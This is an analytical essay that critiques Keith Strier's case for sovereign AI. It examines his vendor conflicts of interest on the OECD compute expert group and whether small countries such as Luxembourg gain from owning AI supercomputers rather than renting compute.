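# Critiques of Keith Strier's case for sovereign AI and national computing capacity

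## What does Keith Strier say governments should do about AI computing?

Keith Strier is a senior vice president at AMD, a Californian chip designer. He has worked with governments on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2017, first as a consultant and later for companies that sell the hardware. He is a prominent advocate of sovereign AI, the idea that a nation should be able to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. He argues that computing power will largely determine which countries grow rich from AI, so governments should measure it, plan for it and invest in it.

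Critics of sovereign AI object that the people advising governments often sell the equipment, and that a small country may never recover the cost. They also argue that buying it can make the country more dependent on the seller, and that citizens may not share in any control their government gains. Most of these critics write about Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, or its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Few name Strier, whose claims differ from Huang's in ways that bear on these objections.

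### From consultant to chip seller

Strier joined the consulting and accounting firm EY in 2014 and became its global AI leader for advisory services in January 2018 (EY, 2018). By then he was advising public agencies as well as large companies. EY's clients included Estonia, whose chief information officer, Siim Sikkut, says in EY's *Welcome to e-stonia* that "we're a small country; we can't do everything." EY supported the national AI taskforce, briefed it on policy and industry trends, and helped to choose a law firm for the legal framework. Its tasks did not include buying computers. Strier says in the same account that a country has to set priorities because AI touches every part of government and society.

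By January 2021 Strier had moved to Nvidia as vice president of worldwide AI initiatives. According to the company's biography, NVIDIA's *Keith Strier*, he was responsible for its "strategic and commercial engagements with foreign governments" and for AI Nations, a programme of public-private partnerships that help governments build sovereign AI. During this period he also chaired, and later co-chaired, an expert group on AI computing at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises its mostly wealthy member countries on economic policy. On 3 September 2024 AMD, Nvidia's rival in AI chips, announced that Strier had joined as senior vice president of global AI markets (AMD, 2024).

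According to his current biography at AMD, Strier "led the development of the first blueprint for building domestic compute capacity". That document is the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023). But according to its acknowledgements, Celine Caira of the OECD's staff led the development and drafting, and Strier co-chaired the expert group with Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic and Tamsin Heath of the British government. The Blueprint is therefore good evidence of what the group was willing to recommend, but weaker evidence of what Strier personally thinks.

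### What the terms mean

AI compute is the specialised chips, servers, networks and software used to train and run AI models. The most important component is usually the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a processor that carries out many calculations at once. Nvidia and AMD sell most of the GPUs used for AI.

Training is the long computation that sets a model's internal numbers, and inference is each later use of the finished model, such as answering one question. A single training run takes far more computing than a single inference, but the OECD notes that inference usually takes more over a model's life, because developers train a model only a few times and people then use it constantly. A country that never trains a large model therefore still needs compute, at home or abroad, to run the models it uses.

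National compute capacity is the AI compute a country can use, and the total depends heavily on what one counts. The Blueprint leaves each government to decide whether "domestic" compute includes a foreign-owned data centre on its soil or machines a ministry rents in another country. A compute divide is unequal access to compute between countries or between groups within one country.

The definition of sovereign AI comes from Nvidia's blog post *What Is Sovereign AI?*, which also sets out the term "AI factory", the company's name for a data centre built to train and run AI models. The English version is credited to Angie Lee and the Portuguese version, on Nvidia's Brazilian site, to Strier, so it is safest to treat the post as the company's text. A later Nvidia post, *How Nations Are Deploying AI for Strategic Priorities*, reuses much of the wording but drops the word "sovereign", mostly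 replacing it with plainer phrases such as "AI capabilities".

In the sovereign AI movement's best-known slogan, Huang told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence (Caulfield, *NVIDIA CEO*). Strier does not go that far in his fullest published argument.

### The argument of 2021

Strier made that argument with Saurabh Mishra, an economist and former Stanford researcher, in the Atlantic Council's *Computing to win*, which the Washington think tank published in 2021. It comes down to four steps:

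1. AI will create great wealth, perhaps trillions of dollars over a decade.
2. Compute decides who captures that wealth. The gains will not spread evenly, and much depends on how governments invest in the machines that make AI possible.
3. Governments neither measure compute nor plan for it. They write policies on data and algorithms and assume that commercial cloud services will have the machines when the need comes.
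4. Governments should therefore draw up a national AI compute plan and invest accordingly.

The Atlantic Council held an event with both men under the same title, and its announcement stated the conclusion that "domestic AI compute capacity" belongs in strategic planning and budget priorities.

Strier's case depends mostly on the claim that compute decides who captures the wealth from AI. In support, Mishra and Strier noted that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, and GPT-3, a language model, each needed millions of dollars' worth of compute. They argued that such costs had left AI research in the hands of a few large companies and elite universities. They also cited a 2019 Stanford workshop of more than a hundred experts, who agreed that growth in computing power was producing measurable improvements in AI. In January 2021 Strier told VentureBeat, a technology news site,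 that the gap then opening between elite and lower-tier universities would also open between nations.

This evidence shows that large models need large machines and that those without the machines fall behind in building such models, but not that computing capacity makes a country richer. A university that cannot train a frontier model loses its place in that line of research, but a country in the same position can still rent capacity or use models trained elsewhere, and its firms may earn a good deal by doing so. Neither the article nor the interview has data linking a country's compute to its later income. Karine Perset, the OECD official in charge of the work, said in the same VentureBeat report that economists could begin to study this link once a common measure existed.

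### Three questions for a head of government

In the VentureBeat interview Strier reduced the planning problem to what a prime minister or president would want to know:

- How much AI infrastructure does the country have?
- Is that more or less than other nations have?
- Is it enough?

Strier said that a leader who cannot answer these questions cannot know whether the country is making the right investments. Perset had a similar worry, saying that some member countries were already making "large but not necessarily well-informed investments". So the concern at the start was that governments would spend badly as well as too little.

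The wording of Strier's questions changed slightly in later versions. In the Atlantic Council article, "AI infrastructure" became "domestic AI compute capacity", and enough meant enough "to support our national AI ambitions". The OECD later added a direct question about how much compute the country needs, which was an improvement because need is hard to determine. Comparing a country with others shows its rank, and a low rank is easily mistaken for a shortage. A government that asks Strier's questions honestly can find that its country already has enough compute, or that renting would be sufficient.

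In 2021 Mishra and Strier wrote that no government leader could answer these questions, and the OECD's Blueprint repeated in 2023 that no country had sufficient data. The situation has improved a little since then. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* lays the groundwork for measuring the AI compute that public cloud companies offer in each country, a category that VentureBeat had reported the original task force would leave out. But the OECD's summary of the paper, which The Living Library reproduces, still describes countries as treating compute as a strategic asset "without systematically tracking its distribution, availability and access".

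### The survey of forty national plans

The only original data in the Atlantic Council article concerns the claim that governments do not plan. Mishra and Strier surveyed forty national AI plans and found that the average plan ran to 23,202 words, of which 269, or 1.2 percent, dealt with AI compute. They likened this to a national transport strategy that gave less than 2 percent of its recommendations to roads, bridges and highways.

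This finding about the documents is striking, and it probably understates how little the typical plan contained on computing, because a few long sections pull up the average. Mishra and Strier named France, Norway, India and Singapore as exceptions with particularly comprehensive sections. But they then described the other 98.8 percent as "vision". That does not fit their own summary a few paragraphs earlier, which listed education, the use of AI in public services and the transformation of older industries among the plans' usual topics. Training engineers, for example, is as much a part of carrying out a strategy as providing servers.

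More importantly, a word count measures attention and does not show that any of the forty countries was short of computing capacity. A government might write two pages on compute and own very little, or write nothing because its universities and companies already rent what they need. Mishra and Strier could not have shown a shortage, since their complaint was that nobody had the figures.

The OECD expert group came closer to measuring need with a public survey, whose preliminary results appear in the Blueprint. Of the respondents, 52 percent reported difficulty getting sufficient AI compute and 30 percent reported no difficulty. Asked for the main barrier, 44 percent named cost, 20 percent expertise and 13 percent availability. Because respondents chose to take part, the results are weak evidence about any one country. They suggest that cost and a lack of skills held people back more often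 than a lack of machines. A new national supercomputer would reduce the cost to users only if someone else paid for their computing time.

### Rent some, own some, and train people

Mishra and Strier recommended a plan with three parts, which they called capacity, effectiveness and resilience. Under capacity they listed options ranging from public cloud services and government-controlled "sovereign" clouds to single workstations. They suggested that fleets of self-driving trucks, parked overnight, might serve as a "virtual" supercomputer. They wrote that partnerships with public cloud companies were "complementary (not in competition)" with investment in domestic machines, and they preferred a mix of public, private and government-controlled systems. The article does not say that every country should own its whole supply, so criticism of Strier on that ground does not apply to it.

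Effectiveness meant having people able to use the machines, and Mishra and Strier raised a serious difficulty for their own case. A nation might acquire enough compute but lack the skills and surrounding ecosystem to use it, in which case "more public investment may not lead to more public benefit." They proposed remedies such as science education, mid-career retraining and professional certificates. They gave no test a government could use, before buying compute, to tell whether it had enough skilled people to justify the purchase.

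Resilience covered a continuity plan to keep essential public research and government functions running, and possibly a strategic reserve of compute. It also covered the environmental impact of large data centres.

The OECD Blueprint keeps this three-part plan and widens the choice of what to buy. It distinguishes "scaling up", which means buying a few large systems for the most demanding models, from "scaling out", which means buying many smaller ones to give more people access. Its examples of scaling out are Thailand and Indonesia, where governments support small clusters in several universities. The Blueprint adds that a good laptop or workstation can give a student or junior researcher valuable AI compute without the overhead costs of a data centre. It also repeats the 2021 warning that a shortage of trained people can leave even state-of-the-art infrastructure poorly used.

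### "You have to build supercomputers"

Five years later, at AMD, Strier spoke more bluntly. "You have to lean in. You have to build supercomputers," he told the GovCon Executive Leadership Summit in Reston, Virginia, according to ExecutiveBiz's *AI Sovereignty Is Key to National Security, Says AMD Global AI Leader*. ExecutiveBiz's *AMD AI Leader Keith Strier to Keynote 2026 GovCon Executive Leadership Summit* (2026) gives the date as 26 February 2026. His audience was executives and officials from the American federal contracting industry, so he was probably not advising small countries such as Estonia. Still, his reported remarks describe governments in general as being in a race. The month before, CES's listing for his AMD-sponsored session at the technology show in Las Vegas had invited nations to stake a claim in a "new global land grab".

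Strier gave several reasons for urgency. He said AI could compress scientific discovery "from 20 years to two years" and that the world was heading for 10,000 times more compute capacity than it has today. ExecutiveBiz's report does not include a date for the compute forecast or explain how he reached it. He also said that all of the world's supercomputing capability is in just 34 countries, and that this was when AI went from being a policy issue to a sovereignty issue.

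In the figure of 34 countries, a country with one modest machine counts the same as the United States, and the OECD had warned against judging national capacity by simple counts of supercomputers. When the OECD added up the measured performance of the machines on the November 2022 Top500 list, a public ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, the United States had 44 percent, Japan 13 percent and China 11 percent. Capability was much more concentrated than "34 countries" implies, and joining the list with a single machine would do little to change a country's position. In addition, many of these computers are used for scientific modelling unrelated to AI.

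The other new element was "silicon diversity", Strier's term for using chips and systems from more than one supplier. "You do not want to lock in your future to one platform," he told the summit, ExecutiveBiz reported. "That is not a resilient thing to do." The 2021 article, written while Strier worked for Nvidia, recommended using several clouds but gave no advice about using several chipmakers. Silicon diversity is also AMD's corporate position. AMD's *Open Ecosystems* (2025), a company post not written by Strier, calls it part of "the best path to digital sovereignty" and says open systems will help buyers avoid vendor lock-in, the high cost of changing supplier once a customer's software depends on one company's products.

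## Does it matter that the adviser sells the chips?

An adviser has a conflict of interest when they are supposed to be impartial but they or their employer would gain from particular advice. Someone in that position can still act in good faith and give excellent advice, so the conflict alone does not show that anyone behaved badly. It does give governments a reason to check the advice, especially where the adviser's employer would benefit.

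As a vice president at Nvidia, Strier sold to governments while also helping governments work out what they needed. An OECD events page listed his commercial work with foreign governments alongside his policy roles: chair for international cooperation on the US National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president; co-chair of the OECD expert group; and the only non-Australian appointee to a think tank at Australia's National AI Centre.

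The overlap matters most at the OECD, because the group there set out to develop a way for any country to judge whether it had enough compute.

### How the OECD group came about

In its one-page concept note *ONE AI Compute Task Force* (October 2020), the OECD wrote that Strier "has indicated interest in co-chairing the task force" and that it would look for another co-chair with complementary expertise. Strier had therefore put himself forward, or at least made his interest known, before the group existed.

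The OECD planned to invite policymakers and public bodies that run computing infrastructure, such as the US National Science Foundation. Most of the other names on its list were companies, including the chipmakers Nvidia, Intel and AMD; the cloud providers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle; several server manufacturers and data centre operators; and consultancies such as Accenture and PwC. The only academic example was a Georgetown University research centre. None of the examples was a finance ministry or an audit office, which check whether government purchases are worth the money.

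Strier then explained the plan in an undated process note, *OECD AI Compute Taskforce*, which he signed as the taskforce's chair without mentioning Nvidia. In it he proposed tools for answering his three questions for a head of government. The tool for comparing countries would help policymakers see "what is needed to ensure their digital sovereignty". His sample goals for judging whether a country had enough compute included supporting economic growth, competing in a global digital economy and attracting start-ups. A country can always grow more, compete better or attract more start-ups, so a government that measures its compute against these goals will struggle to conclude that it has enough.

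The choice of what to count also mattered. Strier cited a prediction that 80 percent of AI compute would move from data centres to phones, vehicles and other devices within a few years. But he judged it impractical to measure trillions of devices and proposed starting with data centres. Public cloud services were hard to assign to any one country, so he suggested recording how much governments planned to use them.

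Both decisions had sensible practical reasons. They would also make a country that rents its computing abroad look worse supplied than it is, and the obvious way to raise a low score would be to add more of the machines that Nvidia supplies chips for. A conflict of interest can have this effect even when everyone involved is honest, because designing a measure takes many small judgements and an adviser can lean slightly in one direction on each of them.

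### Who wrote and approved the Blueprint

Many people besides Strier had been involved by the time the group's main product, the 2023 Blueprint, appeared. According to the OECD, six people co-chaired the group at one time or another: Strier, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Satoshi Matsuoka of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, and three people from the British government. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, contributed to the OECD staff's draft. The OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, which represents governments, approved the paper on 23 December 2022.

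The contributors the OECD thanked included a second Nvidia employee and people from Intel, IBM, Lenovo, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. None of them worked for AMD, although the OECD had named AMD in 2020 as a company to invite.

The OECD disclosed employers, and both the Blueprint and its OECD web page give Strier's title as "Vice President of Worldwide AI Initiatives at NVIDIA". But the title does not show that his job included selling to governments, which readers had to learn elsewhere, for instance from the OECD's own events page. The Blueprint's acknowledgements contain no declarations of financial interest, and neither the concept note nor Strier's process note has a rule on when a co-chair with a commercial stake should stand aside. The OECD may have asked for declarations in private or relied on general rules for outside experts, but these documents do not mention either.

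### What sellers stand to gain

Deeplearning.ai, an AI education company, raised the issue when the task force was starting. Its newsletter item, *Computation as a National Resource*, named Strier as the leader and compared the planned measure to gross domestic product. The writers observed that governments have an incentive to improve their standard statistics, so companies that sell processing power have an incentive to encourage governments to improve the new measure by investing in computing. They accused nobody of misconduct and wrote that if the dynamic gave AI researchers more resources, "we're all for it."

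This is one of the few published criticisms of one of Strier's projects, and the incentive it describes is real. Whether the project was welcome is easier to dispute, because a researcher who receives free computing time and a taxpayer who pays for it may reasonably disagree about whether the supercomputer was a good purchase.

The incentive has since become large. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), puts Nvidia's sovereign AI revenue at roughly $30 billion, or 14 percent of the company's total, and cites a projection of $200 billion "in the coming years". The percentage fits the fiscal year that ended on 25 January 2026, for which Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* reports total revenue of $215.9 billion.

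The $30 billion is less certain than the total. In its commentary, Nvidia divides revenue among data centres, gaming, professional visualisation, cars and other sales, with no separate figure for sovereign AI, and the Stanford researchers qualified their figure with "reportedly". The category is also hard to define, because Nvidia's partners in sovereign projects are often telecommunications companies, and it is unclear when their GPU purchases should count as national infrastructure. The estimate is probably out of date too. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, more than half its revenue for the whole previous fiscal year.

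Sovereign buyers may also matter more to Nvidia than 14 percent suggests. In the last quarter of fiscal 2026, slightly more than half of its data centre revenue came from hyperscalers, the handful of companies that run the largest cloud data centres. As Meinhardt and colleagues point out, those customers are developing chips of their own, and selling through governments and telecoms companies gives Nvidia a broader base. They describe Jensen Huang and Nvidia as "a primary driver and beneficiary" of the term "AI sovereignty". (Huang is no longer chief executive. Nvidia announced his resignation on 12 November 2026, as Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reported.)

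These figures cover Nvidia after Strier had left. They show how valuable the market became, but not what Nvidia earned from governments in 2021, when the OECD group began meeting, or how much Strier's pay depended on such sales. It would be unfair to treat the $30 billion figure as evidence of the motive behind the process note.

No comparable estimate for AMD seems to be public, though the company is clearly pursuing the same customers. AMD's *Building Europe's Sovereign AI Future* offers European buyers "freedom from vendor lock-in". *More About Keith*, AMD's biography of Strier, credits him with building Nvidia's "sovereign AI business".

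The same biography presents the OECD role as a credential and overstates it by claiming that he led the Blueprint's development. Nvidia's biography of him also presented the role as a credential. Public advisory work therefore helps the seller even if it never influences a purchase, because it makes the company's representative more persuasive in the next ministry.

### How good are the replies?

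Governments have a practical reason to involve sellers, who know things that officials do not. The OECD wrote in the Blueprint that a handful of hardware, software and cloud companies dominate the market for AI compute, which limits outsiders' access to reliable data. It added that some supply and demand figures are commercially sensitive. An expert group with no industry members would have known less about how people use AI compute and what it costs.

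That is a good argument for consulting Nvidia, but a weaker one for letting it co-chair the group. The OECD was still reporting a lack of data after the group had met for more than a year and a half under a co-chair from Nvidia, which presumably has good records of its own sales. Strier's expertise may have added something to the Blueprint, but his presence did not fill the data gap that the group was set up to address.

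Strier's affiliation was also public. Global Government Forum's *OECD audits global capacity to support government AI* (2021) mentioned his Nvidia post when it reported the group's launch, and said that some members would come from hardware makers and cloud companies. It would therefore be unfair to accuse him of posing as a disinterested expert. But a minister who knows that the co-chair works for Nvidia still can't tell which of the group's judgements would have been different under a different co-chair.

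The other co-chairs are a better safeguard, at least against favouritism. A British official or a Japanese supercomputing director had no evident reason to prefer Nvidia to its competitors. They offer less protection against a belief that most of the group may have shared, that compute deserves more attention and more public money. People who run supercomputers, develop AI models or sell chips are all likely to think so. Clark made the case at the launch by comparing compute to electricity and oil, which governments would struggle to make policy about if nobody measured them. Someone with nothing to sell could sincerely believe this and still push governments to buy too much.

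The strongest evidence in Strier's favour is the Blueprint's text. The Blueprint consists mostly of questions and prescribes no particular purchase, and the OECD told policymakers that the best approach depends on a country's context and needs. An adviser trying to use the OECD to sell GPUs would presumably have wanted more definite advice.

Even so, the text slightly favours investment. The OECD included two sample country profiles, each with a short list of things a policymaker "might wish to" do. For an emerging economy with few data centres, the list ends with planning "to build a baseline of compute capacity", and for an advanced economy that already has many, it ends with planning "to double down on existing investments". Neither list includes finding that current capacity is adequate and spending the money on something else. If the newsletter's argument is right, we would expect an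 error in this direction, but enthusiasm alone could explain it, and the governments on the committee approved the wording.

### What changed when Strier moved to AMD

Strier's change of employer in 2024 offers a rough test of how far his advice depends on his job, because the product changed while his customers stayed much the same.

Most of his message did not change. In the process note he had already described a mixed approach, with governments investing in domestic machines to "maintain infrastructure sovereignty" and working with public cloud companies to widen access. At AMD he still presents compute as national infrastructure and urges governments to build it. CES listed his January 2026 session as "AI as Infrastructure: A New Competitive Frontier for Nations, presented by AMD". This consistency may reflect conviction, but it is weak evidence of it, because both companies gain when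 governments buy more compute.

The new element is silicon diversity, which appears in neither the process note nor the 2021 article. Others at AMD recommend it too. According to Semiconductor Digest, Strier reports to Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer. Papermaster told Computer Weekly that Europe would be well placed if it kept a diversity of supply and avoided supplier lock-in. AMD went further in its 2025 post on open ecosystems, saying that no single entity should control any part of the technology.

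Advising governments to use two chip suppliers has a simple commercial explanation. Nvidia leads the market, so a government that uses only one supplier will probably choose Nvidia, while one that uses two is a possible customer for AMD. When Strier worked for Nvidia, the same advice would have sent business to a competitor.

But Strier's concern about relying on one chipmaker could also be sincere. The risk grows with the amount a government buys, and governments were buying far less AI hardware in 2021. The outline for *Why the World Needs AMD for Sovereign AI*, a Beyond CUDA podcast interview with Strier, lists a "GPU land-grab by governments" after the release of ChatGPT. Someone running Nvidia's government business would have been among the first to notice how much these customers had come to rely on one company. Strier may then have joined AMD partly because he already believed governments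 needed a second supplier. The outline describes the move only as one "to scale AI infra", which doesn't establish whether he held that belief beforehand.

The advice is also reasonable regardless of who gives it. A buyer with a credible second supplier can bargain over price and can turn to that supplier if the first stops delivering. Meinhardt and colleagues, who do not work for a chipmaker, also urge governments to choose arrangements that widen their options.

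Better evidence of independence would be advice that lost his employer a sale. Strier could have told a government to buy nothing, recommended AMD's chips while at Nvidia, or, while at AMD, told a ministry whose software already runs well on Nvidia's machines to stay with them. He may have done all of these in private meetings. The nearest example in his published work is the 2021 warning he and Mishra gave, while he worked for Nvidia, about buying compute without the people to use it. The warning is more credible because it came from someone whose company wanted to sell governments the machines.

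## Would a small country gain from its own AI supercomputer?

An adviser with nothing to sell could still recommend a purchase that loses money. The risk is higher in a small country, which has fewer researchers and companies to keep a large machine busy. A government that follows Strier's more recent advice to build supercomputers is relying on four claims:

1. A lack of compute is what holds the country back.
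2. Owning a machine is better than renting or sharing one.
3. Local users will fill it.
4. The benefits exceed those of other public spending.

Strier has argued for the first claim directly. The other three follow from any recommendation to build, although in 2021 he and Mishra favoured a mix of owned and rented capacity. Some of the claims can be true while others are false, since a country may be badly short of compute and still do better to rent it.

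### Is compute the bottleneck?

The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) shares Strier's view. It calls compute "the driver of opportunity in the intelligence era" and warns that countries may lose the benefit of talented graduates who cannot get access to it. One of its economic examples is that cloud computing looked set to make up about 8 percent of India's GDP by 2026. If that is right, it shows that computing services are valuable to India, but not that the Indian government needed to own the machines.

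The same researchers described other shortages that may matter more. Countries in sub-Saharan Africa averaged 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America, and many leaders were struggling to decide in what order to invest in energy, skills and strategy. Denmark has a reliable power supply and an AI supercomputer, Gefion. Yet Gefion's operator, the Danish Centre for AI Innovation, reported in *Danish AI supercomputer set to accelerate digitalization and the use of AI* that more than half of Danish companies expected AI to play a decisive role in the future, but only one in four had implemented it to some degree. Those companies could already rent computing from commercial clouds, so something other than access to computing was probably holding many of them back.

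The best objection to the bottleneck claim is therefore that compute is useful only alongside other things a country may lack. In the Blueprint, the OECD listed a shortage of trained people, weak research networks, unsuitable laws and high costs as reasons a country may use its machines badly. It suggested that governments ask whether they have enough people with the right skills, whether they can attract more, how much computing each sector needs, and whether they have considered partnerships with foreign cloud companies or subsidies for powerful laptops.

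These are good questions, but the OECD did not say which answers would justify buying a machine. A government could get a clearer answer by renting computing time for a year and seeing who applies to use it and what they do with it. If few people apply, buying a machine would be premature. If applicants use up all the time, the government has evidence of demand and a rough idea of how large a machine to buy.

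### What does an hour of computing cost?

The choice between owning and renting depends heavily on utilisation, the share of a machine's available hours spent on useful work. An owner pays for the machine whether or not anyone uses it. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

**Cost per useful GPU-hour = (purchase cost ÷ years of life + yearly running cost) ÷ (GPUs × 8,760 × utilisation)**

A hypothetical machine with 1,000 GPUs would cost $40 million to buy and $3 million a year to run. Over a five-year life, that is $11 million a year. Each GPU-hour used would cost about $1.57 at 80 percent utilisation and $4.19 at 30 percent.

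Luxembourg is buying a machine of almost exactly this size, called MeluXina-AI. The *Projet de loi autorisant le Gouvernement à financer l'acquisition, l'hébergement et l'exploitation* (Chambre des Députés, 2025) budgeted €80 million for the purchase and €32 million for five years of running costs. In a parliamentary question (Chambre des Députés, 2026), the deputy Françoise Kemp gave the same €112 million total for the contract announced in July 2026 and said the machine would have 1,008 GPUs. Spread over five years, the total comes to €22.4 million a year.

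| Utilisation | Illustrative machine | MeluXina-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $1.57 | €3.17 |
| 50% | $2.51 | €5.07 |
| 30% | $4.19 | €8.46 |

The real machine, MeluXina-AI, costs at least twice as much per hour as the invented one. Two corrections would lower its figures a little. More than half of the running budget is for electricity and cooling, and an idle machine uses less of both. The machine might also last longer than five years. An official from Luxembourg's economy ministry told a committee that such machines last five to seven years, according to the Chambre des Députés' *Procès-verbal de la réunion du 12 juin 2025* (2025). Over seven years at 80 percent utilisation, the cost would fall to about €2.52 an hour.

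A fair comparison of these figures with current rental prices needs a quote for the same chip, because a new GPU can do several times as much computing in an hour as an old one. Kemp did not name the chip in MeluXina-AI. She asked the ministers how its charges would compare with those of commercial providers, but no reply seems to be public yet.

Even without a quote, the formula gives the level of use at which owning becomes cheaper. With every GPU busy all year, MeluXina-AI would cost about €2.54 an hour. If a comparable GPU rented for €4 an hour, Luxembourg would need to keep its own machine busy 63 percent of the time to break even. At €6 it would need 42 percent, and at €2.50 renting would be cheaper however busy the machine was. (These rental prices are hypothetical. A renter who reserves GPUs for a year to get a discount also pays for idle hours.)

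An owner's machine also falls behind as newer ones improve, which the formula leaves out. Luxembourg's existing supercomputer, MeluXina, was the 37th most powerful in the world when it opened in 2021 and had fallen to 89th by the time of the 2025 bill. The Tony Blair Institute reported in 2024 that the computing power a dollar buys in Nvidia chips had been growing by 30 percent a year. If that continued, a dollar spent four years after the purchase would buy nearly three times as much. A renter can move to newer chips and may get some of that saving, but an owner has already paid for the older ones.

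### Will local users fill the machine?

Figures on how busy similar machines are would help answer this question, but they are mostly missing for the newest machines in small, rich European countries.

Denmark's Gefion cost 700 million kroner to establish, according to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The AI supercomputer Gefion will turbocharge Danish research*. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private charity, paid 600 million and the state investment fund EIFO paid the rest, so Danish taxpayers paid a seventh of the initial investment. The Danish Centre for AI Innovation, which runs Gefion, now lists more than 1,540 GPUs of two generations. In a statement from the centre, its departing chief executive spoke of "strong demand from users" but gave no numbers. Without running costs or a utilisation rate, nobody outside the company can calculate the cost of each hour Gefion is used.

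IZUM's *Resources and shares* details the capacity of Vega, the supercomputer it hosts in Slovenia, but not how much of it people use. Vega has 240 GPUs for computing jobs, which gives about 2.1 million GPU-hours a year if they run nonstop. Slovenia keeps 65 percent, and the rest goes to users approved by EuroHPC, the European body that jointly funds supercomputers. Up to a fifth of the national share is for industry, equivalent to at most about 31 GPUs running all year, shared among all companies in Slovenia. We can't tell from capacity alone whether that is plenty or far too little for a country of two million people.

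Luxembourg already runs one supercomputer and is buying another, so it should have the best evidence. But LuxProvide, which operates the existing machine, spent two years buying it and another year and a half getting it to work before it began a strategy of approaching companies and researchers, according to Delano, a Luxembourg news outlet. In the 2025 bill, the government assured parliament that LuxProvide had sized the new machine to meet national needs after analysing each sector in detail. In July 2026, Kemp was still asking which demand estimates the size was based on. She also asked for three years of utilisation figures and the number and types of users.

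In December 2024, EuroHPC and Luxembourg announced more than 2,100 AI accelerators, but the signed contract is for 1,008 GPUs at the same price. Kemp asked whether this was a smaller project, a different design or a different way of counting. The answer matters because 2,100 GPUs at 80 percent utilisation would have cost €1.52 per GPU-hour, though Luxembourg has lost nothing if each GPU in the contract does the work of two in the original plan.

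High utilisation is weaker evidence that a supercomputer is worth its cost when its users are subsidised. Luxembourg gives start-ups partly free access to MeluXina and offers small and medium-sized firms a programme called "Cashback 80%". A firm that pays a fifth of the price may run jobs it would not run at full price. There can still be good reasons to subsidise young companies.

The evidence of demand from academic researchers is better. In Sweden, which is larger than any of these three countries, the national supercomputing organisation, NAISS, served 3,352 approved research projects in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and at least 1,447 scientific papers acknowledged its resources. These figures cover all kinds of scientific computing, but they suggest that a country with many active research groups can find users for a public machine. When NAISS applied for new long-term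 funding, however, it wanted the extra money mainly for a much larger user support organisation.

Publishing utilisation figures is not especially difficult. Cineca, the Italian supercomputing centre, includes a *Hardware Utilization* page in its regular service statistics. Governments that ask taxpayers for a second machine could reasonably publish utilisation figures for the first.

### Is a small country's budget too small to matter?

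ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, argues that sovereign AI is hopeless because national budgets are too small compared with those of American cloud companies. It criticizes Jensen Huang and Nvidia and does not mention Strier. It defines sovereign AI as countries having their own large language models on their own compute. It reports that the four largest American cloud companies are projected to spend $690 billion on capital investment in 2026. Canada's strategy totals $2 billion and India's AI mission $1.25 billion.

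These spending figures are secondhand, and at least one other figure in the article looks wrong or incomplete. ICTworks puts EuroHPC's total at roughly $2 billion, while Luxembourg's government gave its budget as €8.5 billion for 2018 to 2027. The larger figure makes little difference to the argument, because EuroHPC's ten-year budget would still be less than 2 percent of what four companies are expected to spend in one year. The entire MeluXina-AI project is about one five-thousandth of that spending.

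I think this rules out any plan by a small country to compete with the largest models. It also weakens the argument in Strier's 2021 article, which used the cost of training models such as GPT-3 to argue that governments should plan for compute. If the problem is that only a few companies can afford such models, a machine with 1,000 GPUs will not solve it.

But most governments have more modest aims. For *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, indexed 185 government-backed projects and found that most countries with model projects adapt existing open-weight models, which anyone can download. They add local languages and knowledge at a fraction of the cost of a frontier model. A country might also want compute for weather forecasting, medical research, or running models that others have trained, and it could do any of these things without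 outspending Amazon.

A machine of Gefion's size can train even a fairly large model from scratch. According to CNAS, a group led by the South Korean company SK Telecom trained a 519-billion-parameter model on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia GPUs in about 73 days. The main training run therefore took between 1.8 and 2.7 million GPU-hours, not counting failed experiments or staff. This is evidence against ICTworks's objection, but it doesn't strengthen the case for buying a machine. A country that wants one national language model needs about a thousand GPUs for a few months, and renting is usually the sensible way to meet such a short need.

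### Sharing a machine, or spending the money on people

Small countries can also buy a share of a larger machine. EuroHPC's shared systems had 30,324 GPUs in late 2025, with another 27,104 on the way (Wood 2025, *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*). Estonia joined Finland, Denmark, Norway, Poland and Czechia in a successful bid for a machine in the Finnish town of Kajaani. Sharing lets a country use a bigger system than it could afford alone, and a machine with users in six countries is less likely to sit idle.

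Luxembourg hosts MeluXina-AI and shares it with EuroHPC. Each pays half the cost and gets half the computing time. The government told the Chambre des Députés that this would bring economies of scale and access to European expertise. Paying half the cost does not halve the price of each hour, because Luxembourg also gets only half the hours. Luxembourg gets the whole machine after five years, but the ministry official expected its chips would probably need replacing by then.

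The drawback of sharing is that someone else decides who gets time. Researchers seeking time on Cineca's machines through its grant schemes, for instance, apply to periodic calls and go through peer review. That works for a research project planned months ahead, but a government running a public service that has to answer citizens' questions every day would need either a guaranteed share or a commercial contract.

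Spending on skills is harder to compare because it produces different benefits, but Luxembourg's plan shows the current balance between hardware and skills. It includes €112 million over five years for the machine and €14 million over three years for services to help companies and researchers use AI. These services are supposed to bring users to the machine, but they are funded for two years less. The official estimated that continuing them without European money would cost an extra €2.3 million a year.

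Luxembourg's national share of the supercomputer's cost is €56 million, or €11.2 million a year. At an assumed €100,000 a year each, the same money would employ 112 specialists, though they would need computers too. A government has to make this comparison to know whether the supercomputer is the better choice.

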